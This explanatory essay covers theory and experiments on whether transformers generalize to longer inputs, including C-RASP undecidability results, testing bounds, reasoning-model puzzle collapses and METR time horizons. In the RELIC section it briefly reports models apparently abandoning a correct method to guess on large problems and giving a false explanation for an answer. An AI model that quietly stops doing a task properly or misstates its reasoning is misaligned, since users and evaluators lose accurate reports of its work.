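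N(c) is always finite because only finitely many functions have complexity at most c, but it may be impossible to calculate. We could test each pair of programs on longer and longer strings until their answers differ, but the search never ends if both programs compute the same function. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound on N(c) exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class compute the same function. With such a bound, the algorithm can decide by comparing the two programs on all strings up to that length. Conversely, we can use an algorithm that decides equivalence to set aside the equivalent pairs, and the search ends for all the others.

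Linguists and programmers use context-free grammars to describe nested structure. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of these grammars, whether the two agree on all inputs. So there is no general way to calculate a safe test length for a model that might have learned any context-free grammar up to a given size.

### A small language for what transformers compute

To apply this to transformers, we need a way to describe the functions they can compute. A transformer's *attention* takes a weighted average over earlier positions. If the weights are equal, the average gives the share of earlier positions that have some feature, which is a count divided by a length. C-RASP is a small programming language built around such counts. Each line of a program is true or false at every position of the string. A line can check which letter is at that position, combine other lines with "and", "or" and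 "not", or count how many positions so far satisfy another line, add and subtract such counts, and compare the result with a constant. The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the final position.

A one-line program can check whether a string has more a's than b's: the number of a's minus the number of b's is greater than 0. Checking that brackets match, with at most four open at once, takes three lines. Here a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one:

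1. *In range*: the number of a's so far minus the number of b's so far is between 0 and 4.
2. *Always in range*: the number of positions so far where line 1 is false is 0.
3. *Accept*: line 2 is true, and the numbers of a's and b's so far are equal.

For the string aabb, the difference in line 1 goes 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts the string. For abba, the difference goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so line 1 is false at the third letter and the program rejects the string. The program has two layers because line 2 counts positions where another count is out of range.

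Changing the 4 to a 5 gives a program that agrees with this one on every string of up to nine letters. The shortest string on which they differ is aaaaabbbbb.

According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026), programs in the language C-RASP compute exactly the same functions as transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention. In experiments, transformers tend to extend a task to longer inputs if a C-RASP program can do it, and to fail if none can.

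### One layer, and some programs with two

Chen and colleagues first consider strings of 0s and 1s and one-layer rules of the form

a × (number of 1s) − b × (length) > d,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. They prove that strings of up to about T² letters, times a constant, are enough to tell any two such rules apart.

We can see why by plotting each string on a graph, with its length on the horizontal axis and its number of 1s on the vertical axis. Each rule is a straight line that separates the strings it accepts from those it rejects, and two rules disagree about a string only if its point lies between their lines. If the lines aren't parallel, their slopes differ by at least 1/T², so by 3T² letters they are at least one unit apart vertically and some whole number of 1s must lie between them. If the lines are parallel, short strings are enough to reveal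 any disagreement.

For T = 10, that means strings of up to 300 letters. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ of these, but the rules depend only on a string's length and its number of 1s, so it is enough to test one string for each combination, which takes about 45,000 tests.

Chen and colleagues also found a limit for some two-layer programs. The first layer has K checks, each testing whether the share of 1s so far exceeds some fraction. The second layer counts the positions where each check is true and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of the string's length. The limit is T raised to a power proportional to K, so it grows exponentially with the number of checks.

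Their proof treats a string as a path on the same graph. The program's answer depends only on the share of time the path spends above each of K lines. If two programs disagree on some string, they disagree on a whole region of possible shares. That region can't be arbitrarily small because the programs contain only small whole numbers, so a long enough string can produce shares inside it.

### Why two layers can be too many

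Yang and colleagues prove that no computable limit on test length exists for two-layer C-RASP programs in general. Their proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such algorithm exists. Yang and colleagues turn any such equation into a two-layer program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution.

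In these strings, the value of the variable x is the number of x's. Any polynomial equation can be broken down into steps of the form x = c, x + y = z and x × y = z. The first two are easy to check by counting. For multiplication, the program accepts only strings with a particular pattern. The string for 3 × 2 = 6 is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

without the spaces. It has three x's, two y's and six z's.

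A C-RASP program can only compare totals counted from the start of the string, so it can't directly check that the second block of z's has three letters. The capital Z's make this check possible by cancelling each block of z's before the next one begins. At every y, the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the number of Z's so far must equal the number of z's. Yang and colleagues then join the strings for all the steps, with a separator between them, and require each variable to have the same value throughout.

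No algorithm can calculate a safe test length for two-layer programs, because it would let us solve Hilbert's tenth problem, which is undecidable. With such an algorithm, we could compare the program for any equation with a program that rejects everything, on all strings up to the safe length. The equation would have a solution exactly when the two programs differed on at least one of those strings.

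Even for equations that mathematicians can solve, two programs may agree on all inputs up to a very great length before they differ. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y greater than 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. A short program for this equation accepts only strings that encode such a solution, and those strings contain x² copies of one letter. The program therefore rejects every string of fewer than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters, so nobody could distinguish it by testing from a program that rejects everything.

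This result is compatible with the limit Chen and colleagues found, because their two-layer programs can't use constants such as the 4 in the bracket program. Yang and colleagues prove that this restricted class can't match brackets up to a fixed depth.

### Counting only up to a threshold

Real computers round numbers inside attention too. A transformer that does all its arithmetic with a fixed set of numbers can count only up to some threshold, because after enough terms a sum overflows or stops changing. Yang and colleagues show that such *fixed-precision* transformers match a version of C-RASP that can add counts but not subtract them. That version can check whether a string has at least five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's.

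For these programs, the safe test length is at most exponential in the size of the program. The proof replaces "at least three a's" with "an a, with an a before it, and another a before that". This can make the program exponentially longer, since a number with 20 binary digits can stand for a million repetitions. But by an earlier theorem, if a program written this way accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the program's size. The limit follows from applying this theorem to a program that accepts exactly the strings on which two others disagree.

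The limit cannot be much smaller. Suppose the alphabet has only the letter a. The program "there are exactly 1,000,000 a's" is short, but it differs from "reject everything" only on the string of 1,000,000 a's.

Any learner may need infeasibly long examples to find the right program. Yang and colleagues offer this as one reason why trained transformers eventually get worse on longer strings, even when they generalize from 50 letters to 150 or from 40 to 500. Ordinary training could also miss the right program for other reasons, which the theory doesn't cover.

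In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a tester can cover exponentially long inputs without trying every string. They write repeated parts in shorthand, so that a million a's become "a, 1,000,000 times". Any two different programs of the kind they study disagree on some string whose shorthand is only polynomially long. A tester can therefore skip most long strings and try only the highly repetitive ones. This reduces the number of tests from doubly exponential to exponential in the size of the program.

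Zetzsche and colleagues use this result to explain why transformers can fail to extend a task to longer strings even when C-RASP can express it. C-RASP can't express the task "is the number of a's even?", and transformers are known to extend it poorly. If the string may have at most k a's, C-RASP can express the task by listing the cases 0, 2, 4 and so on, so transformers should be able to extend it, but in experiments they don't, even for k = 50. The list grows with k, and the upper limit on the number of training strings needed is exponential in the program's size, so it is exponential in k. For the task "more than k a's", the program only has to contain the digits of k, and the limit is polynomial in k. In experiments, transformers extended this second task much better. The explanation is plausible, but an upper limit on the examples a learner needs doesn't prove that it needs that many.

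### Automata that never go back

The results so far are stated in terms of program size, but a tester is more likely to know the network's size. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give a length C that depends on the network itself. If two fixed-precision transformers give the same outputs on every string of up to C letters, they do so on all strings.

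The proof builds an automaton that reads a string and detects whether the two transformers have disagreed yet. Once these transformers read a letter, its information stays in memory, so the automaton can never return to a state it has left.

For example, suppose one transformer answers yes once the string has started with a and later contained a b. A second transformer answers yes only once another a has followed that b. If the first letter is b, both will always answer no, so the automaton moves to a state that means "they will never disagree". If the first letter is a, the automaton moves to a state where it stays until a b arrives, and then it moves to "they have disagreed". The string aaab leads to disagreement, but its second and third a's don't change the automaton's state, so deleting them gives a shorter string, ab, that leads to the same disagreement.

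This works in general. In a shortest string that leads to disagreement, every letter must move the automaton to a new state, or we could delete that letter and get a shorter string that still leads to disagreement. Since the automaton never returns to a state it has left, the string can't be longer than the longest chain of states, which has length at most C.

Henry and colleagues give two formulas for the limit and use the smaller result. One grows in proportion to the number of layers but exponentially with the width of each attention head. The other doesn't depend on width. For L layers and an alphabet of s letters, it is the binomial coefficient (rL + s) choose s, where r depends on how many equal terms attention can add before the sum overflows.

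### A few long strings or many short ones

An exhaustive test for s = 2 and C = 20 needs about a million strings. These transformers give an output at every position, so each string of 20 letters also tests all its shorter beginnings, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such strings. For larger alphabets or longer chains, exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible. Henry and colleagues therefore also consider a model trained on N random strings, drawn uniformly from all those with at most K letters. If the model gets all of these right, then with high probability its failure rate on random strings up to any greater length is at most

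ρB / (N × a).

Here B grows with the size of the networks and the confidence required, and ρ is s/(s − 1), which is at most 2. The important quantity, a, is the probability of at least C successes in K independent tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. In each state that isn't final, at least one of the s letters moves the automaton forward, so a random letter does so with probability at least 1/s. After C forward moves, the automaton has reached a final state, where the two networks either have already disagreed or never will. Strings of K letters therefore reveal at least a fraction a of all the disagreement that would ever appear.

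If K is less than C, a is zero and the formula guarantees nothing, however many strings the model learns from. At K = C every letter has to be a success, so a = 1/sᶜ and the required number of strings is sᶜ times what it would be for very long strings. With s = 2 and C = 20, that is about a million times as many. The number then falls steeply:

| Longest string (K) | Share of disagreement revealed (a) | Strings needed, relative to very long strings | Total letters, on the same scale |
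|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000095% | 1,048,576 | 21 million |
| 22 | 0.0061% | 16,513 | 363,000 |
| 25 | 0.20% | 491 | 12,300 |
| 30 | 4.9% | 20 | 608 |
| 40 | 56% | 1.8 | 71 |
| 50 | 94% | 1.06 | 53 |
| 60 | 99.7% | 1.003 | 60 |

Lengthening the test strings from 20 letters to 25 cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 2,000. Beyond about 50 letters, extra length helps little, and the total number of letters starts to rise again. Henry and colleagues also construct tasks and input distributions for which the error has a lower bound of the same form, so a better analysis could not remove the trade-off for those tasks.

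They tested the prediction on three kinds of task. The network had to detect whether a string of a's and b's had switched between the letters a certain number of times, detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared, or list which letters had previously followed the current one. They trained ordinary transformers in the usual way, with ten random seeds per setting, and tested them on 2,000 strings that were often five times as long as those in training.

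Harder versions of each task required more and longer training strings. Using longer strings greatly reduced the number needed, as the theory predicts. The size of the trained network mattered much less than the formulas suggest.

The second task shows why. With an alphabet of 15 letters, a random string of 15 letters has only about a three-in-a-million chance of containing them all, so a network that always answers no would get almost every such string right. A random string of 50 letters contains the whole alphabet about 60 per cent of the time, so a handful of examples would show that the network is wrong.

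The experiments support the shape of the trade-off but not the formula's numbers. To match the theory, Henry and colleagues also kept only the runs that got every training string right, so some of their results rest on fewer than ten networks, possibly just one.

### Training data and test data

Most of these theorems are about how much training data a learner needs. Chen and colleagues study a learner that tries programs in order of complexity and returns the first that fits all the examples. If the examples include every string of up to N(c) letters, that program must be the right one. Henry and colleagues study a learner that picks random settings for the network until one fits all the training strings. Nobody uses either method to train large models.

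A tester doesn't need these assumptions. If two functions agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree everywhere, regardless of how the model was produced. When a test covers every string up to that length, it doesn't matter whether the test strings were in the training data, because there are no untested strings up to that length on which the model could be wrong.

Random test strings must be fresh, but a tester needs far fewer of them than a learner. In the formula for the failure rate, B allows for every network that training might have produced, whereas the tester assesses only one and can use the rule of three. If the model gets all n fresh random strings of up to K letters right, the rule gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 3/n on its failure rate for such strings. A step in the proof from Henry and colleagues converts this into a limit of 3ρ/(n × a) on its failure rate for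 random strings up to any greater length.

For s = 2 and C = 20, passing 3,000 tests on strings of up to 50 letters bounds the failure rate on longer strings at about 0.2 per cent. The bound rises to 4 per cent if the test strings have at most 30 letters, and to an almost uninformative 98 per cent if they have at most 25.

As with any random sample, these limits are only averages. A model that goes wrong whenever the first 20 letters are all a's would almost certainly pass a random test, but the exhaustive test would catch it.

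### Limits for deployed models

None of this applies unless a network in the class can carry out the right procedure. School addition fails this condition because carries can start, stop and start again, and an automaton that tracks them has to return to states it has left. No fixed-precision transformer of the kind Henry and colleagues study can therefore add numbers of every length in one pass.

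The theory also leaves out *position encodings*, which deployed models use to represent where each word is in the input. As a partial substitute, Henry and colleagues analyse attention heads that attend only to the last W positions. With L layers, the chance that the automaton moves forward falls from 1/s per letter to 1/s^(WL+1) per block of WL + 1 letters. Even with an alphabet of two letters, two layers and a window of one position, the chance is only one in eight per block of three letters.

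Large alphabets are also a problem, because the most efficient string length is roughly s × C, where s is the alphabet size. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary may contain 100,000 of them. Even with C = 20, the strings would have about two million tokens. In addition, few real texts resemble random sequences of tokens.

The equivalence result also requires the two networks to output exactly the same numbers at every position. This is a smaller obstacle because the argument also works if we compare only yes-or-no answers, as Henry and colleagues explain.

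The greatest difficulty is the size of the constants. In the common 16-bit number format, the largest number is about 65,500 and the smallest positive one is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If the computer rounds a sum only at the end, it can take about 1.1 trillion of the smallest terms to make the total overflow, so r is about 1.1 trillion. For two layers and two letters, the formula that doesn't depend on width then gives a C of about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Henry and colleagues accept that their results predict how the requirements grow but don't give realistic numbers for a particular model.

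A better proof could lower these figures, but they would still depend on the number format. Henry and colleagues construct a number format in which attention overflows after k terms, and two small networks that use it. One network marks every position from the second on, and the other does so only until its attention overflows. The two agree on every string of up to k + 1 letters and disagree on all longer ones, much like plus and quus.

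## What do success and failure on ever larger problems show?

When theory gives no usable limit on length, a tester can still make the problems larger and see how accuracy changes. This requires a *difficulty parameter*, a number that sets how large an instance is while the correct procedure stays the same. Examples are the number of digits in a sum and the number of discs in the Tower of Hanoi.

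In that puzzle, discs of different sizes start in a stack on one of three pegs. The player has to rebuild the stack on another peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles its length, but the same rule solves the puzzle for 3 discs and for 20.

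### The shape of the curve

Suppose one model has memorised every sum of numbers with up to three digits and knows nothing else. Another is the short-carry model, which loses a carry that has to pass through three or more columns. The last one follows the school algorithm but makes a random slip in 0.045 per cent of columns. On random sums they would score as follows:

| Digits | Memorised sums | Short-carry | School algorithm with slips |
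|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 64% | 64% |

The lookup table's accuracy drops to zero just beyond the largest sums it holds. The other two curves are almost the same, although only one of the models has a systematic fault. On random digits, the systematic errors are as rare and irregular as the slips.

Small error rates have large effects on long problems. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all t moves right with probability pᵗ. A ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a model with p = 0.999 would produce a fully correct solution only about 36 per cent of the time.

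| Discs | Moves | Solved at 99.9% accuracy per move | Solved at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically never |

If a model solves a smaller share of puzzles as they get larger, that alone doesn't show that it uses a shortcut. Someone who saw only the share solved might wrongly conclude that the 99.9 per cent model understands eight discs but not twelve.

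The errors are more informative. Comparing sums of equal length with and without long carries would distinguish the short-carry model from a slipping model, which would do about equally well on both. The tester can also give the model a correct position from the middle of a large puzzle and ask for the next move. If the model has the right procedure and slips at a constant rate, its accuracy on that move shouldn't depend on the number of discs.

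Repeating a problem also helps tell a bug from a slip, because a slip, unlike a bug, usually doesn't recur. But if a model always picks its most probable next word, it may make the same slip each time it sees the same input. The tester then has to change an irrelevant detail, such as the labels on the discs.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) started a long debate with an experiment of this kind. In it, Apple researchers, including several who had helped create GSM-Symbolic, used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering.

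| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue counters in a row with one gap, by sliding and jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
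| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving one block at a time | Depends on the arrangement |

A program checked every move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. For Claude and DeepSeek, Shojaee and colleagues also tested versions that didn't reason at length. These did as well as the reasoning models, or better, on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although they were well below their output limit.

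Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the experiment's design. At about ten tokens a move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the solution for only 12 or 13 discs. Some models stopped early and said that the pattern continued. The River Crossing test also included unsolvable puzzles, because a boat for three can't take six or more pairs across, and the scoring counted every answer to them as a failure.

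Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran few trials. This is good evidence that the models could state the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online. It also doesn't test whether the models could carry out the algorithm move by move without running a program.

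In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that the models were already failing at seven or eight discs, well within the output limit. Most of the failures were wrong moves, not unfinished lists. In eight-disc puzzles, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, but that doesn't explain why they make a wrong move around move 40.

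The revised paper also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it computes, and it solved 18 per cent of the eight-disc puzzles this way. When it always picked the most probable token, it failed at eight discs. So random sampling didn't cause the collapse, although the model can still compute the probabilities inaccurately.

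Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split the Tower of Hanoi into stages and asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each stage where the last answer ended. The model still had trouble at around eight discs, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

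River Crossing gave the opposite result. On solvable puzzles, Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this takes all 100 pairs over in 197 crossings. A boat for three allows far fewer safe moves. The number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty unless the size of the boat stays fixed, because changing the boat changes the procedure.

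A constant error rate per move doesn't explain where Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistakes in the original experiment. If the first mistake comes at around move 40 and every move is equally risky, the error rate is about 2.5 per cent a move. A model with that error rate would solve fewer than half of the five-disc puzzles, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its first mistake also came after more than 100 moves with ten discs but before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve discs begins with the entire solution for ten, so the model was failing on moves that it could make in the smaller puzzle. The number of discs must have affected either how reliably the model worked or which method it used.

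### Errors that build up

A correct procedure doesn't have to slip at a constant rate. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small inaccuracies in a network's attention add up over a long text, and that the network outputs a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. They treat the total error as having q independent components, each following a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the length c of the task. The accuracy is the probability that the total stays below the threshold. For q = 2, the formula is

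accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures how noisy the model is. Here is that curve beside one for a constant error rate, with both set to 50 per cent at 200 steps:

| Steps | Constant error rate | Errors that build up (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 100 | 71% | 94% |
| 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 25% | 16% |
| 800 | 6% | 4% |

On this account, a model can have the right procedure, score almost perfectly on small problems and then fail abruptly on larger ones, so an abrupt failure doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut.

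Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to write the first c moves of a ten-disc solution. They numbered the discs in a random order so a memorised solution wouldn't work, and told the model how to find each move. Accuracy still fell as c grew, following the predicted curve. Because the number of discs never changed, this fall can't come from the model treating larger puzzles differently.

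The formula fitted nearly every task, but with two adjustable numbers it can fit many smooth curves, including some that a shortcut might produce. Its one complete failure, on ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, is more informative. The model's accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer, and Raju and Netrapalli suspected that it was using different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow a single algorithm digit by digit, the erratic pattern disappeared and the formula fitted.

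The same issue had arisen earlier over multiplication, when Dziri and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that language models failed on larger problems and suggested that transformers might be unable to combine many simple steps. That was a reasonable concern about models that answered directly, but writing out intermediate steps provably extends what a transformer can compute. Raju and Netrapalli had their three models multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, and accuracy again followed the curve for accumulating errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to label each digit with its place, did better than the stronger Pro model with an ordinary prompt. A better prompt wouldn't have helped if the network had been incapable of multiplying.

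### Knowing the plan and carrying it out

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish *planning* (deciding what steps to take) from *execution* (carrying them out). They think the Apple experiment mostly measured execution, because the models made many correct moves before their first mistake.

Their own test removes the need for planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the open models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning, by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had kept the total correct at every turn in less than half of its runs.

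If a model's accuracy per step is constant, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

For a 50 per cent chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. The last improvement would be hard to notice on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

However, the accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues found two causes by rewriting the record of the model's earlier answers. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length itself caused some of the drop. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further. They call this second effect *self-conditioning*, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in the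 context. Using a larger model didn't prevent it, but letting the model reason before each answer did.

Because of self-conditioning, one error in a long answer can cause many others, so a tester shouldn't treat them all as independent evidence. The first error and the steps before it are the most useful. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and requires it to write both the move and the resulting position at every step. A checker can then tell whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right move but recorded the position wrongly.

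Reasoning let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, completed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. With a 50 per cent success threshold, 2,100 steps corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps.

Shojaee and colleagues take the models' failure to benefit from a given algorithm as a sign of a deep limitation. Sinha and colleagues conclude from the same result that the models already had the plan but failed to carry it out. They disagree mainly over whether reasoning includes reliable execution. A model that can state the rule but can't follow it for a thousand steps isn't good enough for someone who needs a correct thousand-step answer. But such a model needs a way to check its steps or run them as code, rather than a better rule.

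### Newer models, with and without tools

Models from 2026 can still collapse on long problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems of adjustable depth that were different from the Apple puzzles. At depth 15, without tools, Sol solved 10 out of 10 and Opus solved 6 out of 10. At depth 127, each solved 3 out of 100, and at depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus solved none.

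If each level of depth is one step, a score of 3 per cent at depth 127 implies an accuracy of about 97.3 per cent per step. A model with that accuracy would solve about 66 per cent of the problems at depth 15, which fits Opus's score well. It would have less than a 2 per cent chance of solving all ten, as Sol did, so Sol probably either makes more errors per step as problems get longer or handles deep problems differently. Three problem sizes are too few to tell which.

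Both models solved all ten of the shallow problems when they could use tools. On deep problems in one setting, accuracy was 88 per cent with tools and 1 per cent without them. Shojaee and colleagues had not allowed tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. That was sensible for their question, but most companies would let the model run code. A model with tools and the same model without them are best treated as two systems and tested separately.

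### Changing the method as problems grow

The evidence so far for a change of method has been indirect, but in *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026) could observe the change in the models' written reasoning. They gave models a context-free grammar and a string, and asked whether the grammar generates the string. For example, the rules S → A B, A → x and B → y generate only the string xy. They used 200 grammars with up to 500 rules that combine symbols, and strings of up to 50 symbols.

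The test covered eight models from spring 2025 or earlier, so its results don't describe the models of late 2026. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The best model, o3, averaged 70 per cent, GPT-4.1 mini 63 per cent and o4-mini 59 per cent. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all were near chance with the largest grammars.

A correct method searches for a way to build the string from the rules. With the standard algorithm, the work grows in proportion to the number of rules and the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes 125 times as much work as one of 10. The models' reasoning grew at first but peaked at around a tenth of the permitted length, then shrank as the strings got longer.

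Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models, and checked a sample of its judgements. The models mostly tried to apply the rules to short strings, but increasingly relied on irrelevant clues, such as a string's length, as the strings got longer. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string but explained that a certain symbol was missing. That symbol wasn't in the grammar, so its presence would have been a reason to reject the string.

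This is much better evidence of a shortcut than falling accuracy, because it shows the models no longer using a method they could describe and sometimes use. Their answers also suggest a shortcut. At 50 symbols, GPT-4.1 mini and nano answered yes to nearly everything, whereas GPT-4.1 mostly answered no. Random errors in a search wouldn't make related models differ so much in which answer they favor.

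The case against o3 and o4-mini is weaker because OpenAI doesn't show their full reasoning. Petty and colleagues infer from the shrinking number of tokens that these models also start to guess, which they call "quiet quitting". But the strings that didn't fit the grammar were random. A model can sometimes rule out such strings without a full search, so a shorter chain of thought is a reason to suspect guessing but doesn't prove it.

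### Does passing hard cases imply passing easy ones?

A model that solves a hard problem can also solve an easier one if the hard problem contains it. For example, a model that writes out the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for twelve discs without a mistake has also written out the one for ten. Testers often assume that success on hard problems carries over to easy ones in general, but the short-carry model gets 99.7 per cent of ten-digit sums right and still fails on 4,995 + 5,005.

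Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested the assumption in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in Nature in 2024. They measured difficulty in ways that match people's expectations, such as by the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. The GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models tended to do better on questions that people find easier. But even for the larger and more heavily trained models, no level of difficulty was low enough to guarantee that they would make no errors, or that people would notice the errors they made.

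Later results are consistent with this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five-disc Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. The strongest models of late 2026 still get some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam wrong.

One failure on an easy problem doesn't refute a claim that a model can solve hard ones, because a model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right still fails about 3 per cent of five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Repeated failures on the same kind of easy problem do refute it. To support a claim about all sizes, a tester should therefore sample every size, including the smallest, instead of testing only the largest.

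### Time horizons

Coding and cybersecurity tasks can't be compared by counting discs or digits, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve for the probability of success against human time. The model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the human time at which the curve passes 50 per cent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

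*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated METR's results with new tests that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

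The trend in time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty about human times throughout the calculation. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, but a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

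The time humans need for a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

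A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance in every run, the first two shares would each have been only 1.6 per cent. Most of the variation is between tasks, so trying again won't help much with a task the model has failed every time.

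The 50 per cent point also doesn't establish how short a task must be for a model to be reliable. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. It would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a 13-hour task, but a 99 per cent chance only if the task took 35 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would require many more short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

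The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. When the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

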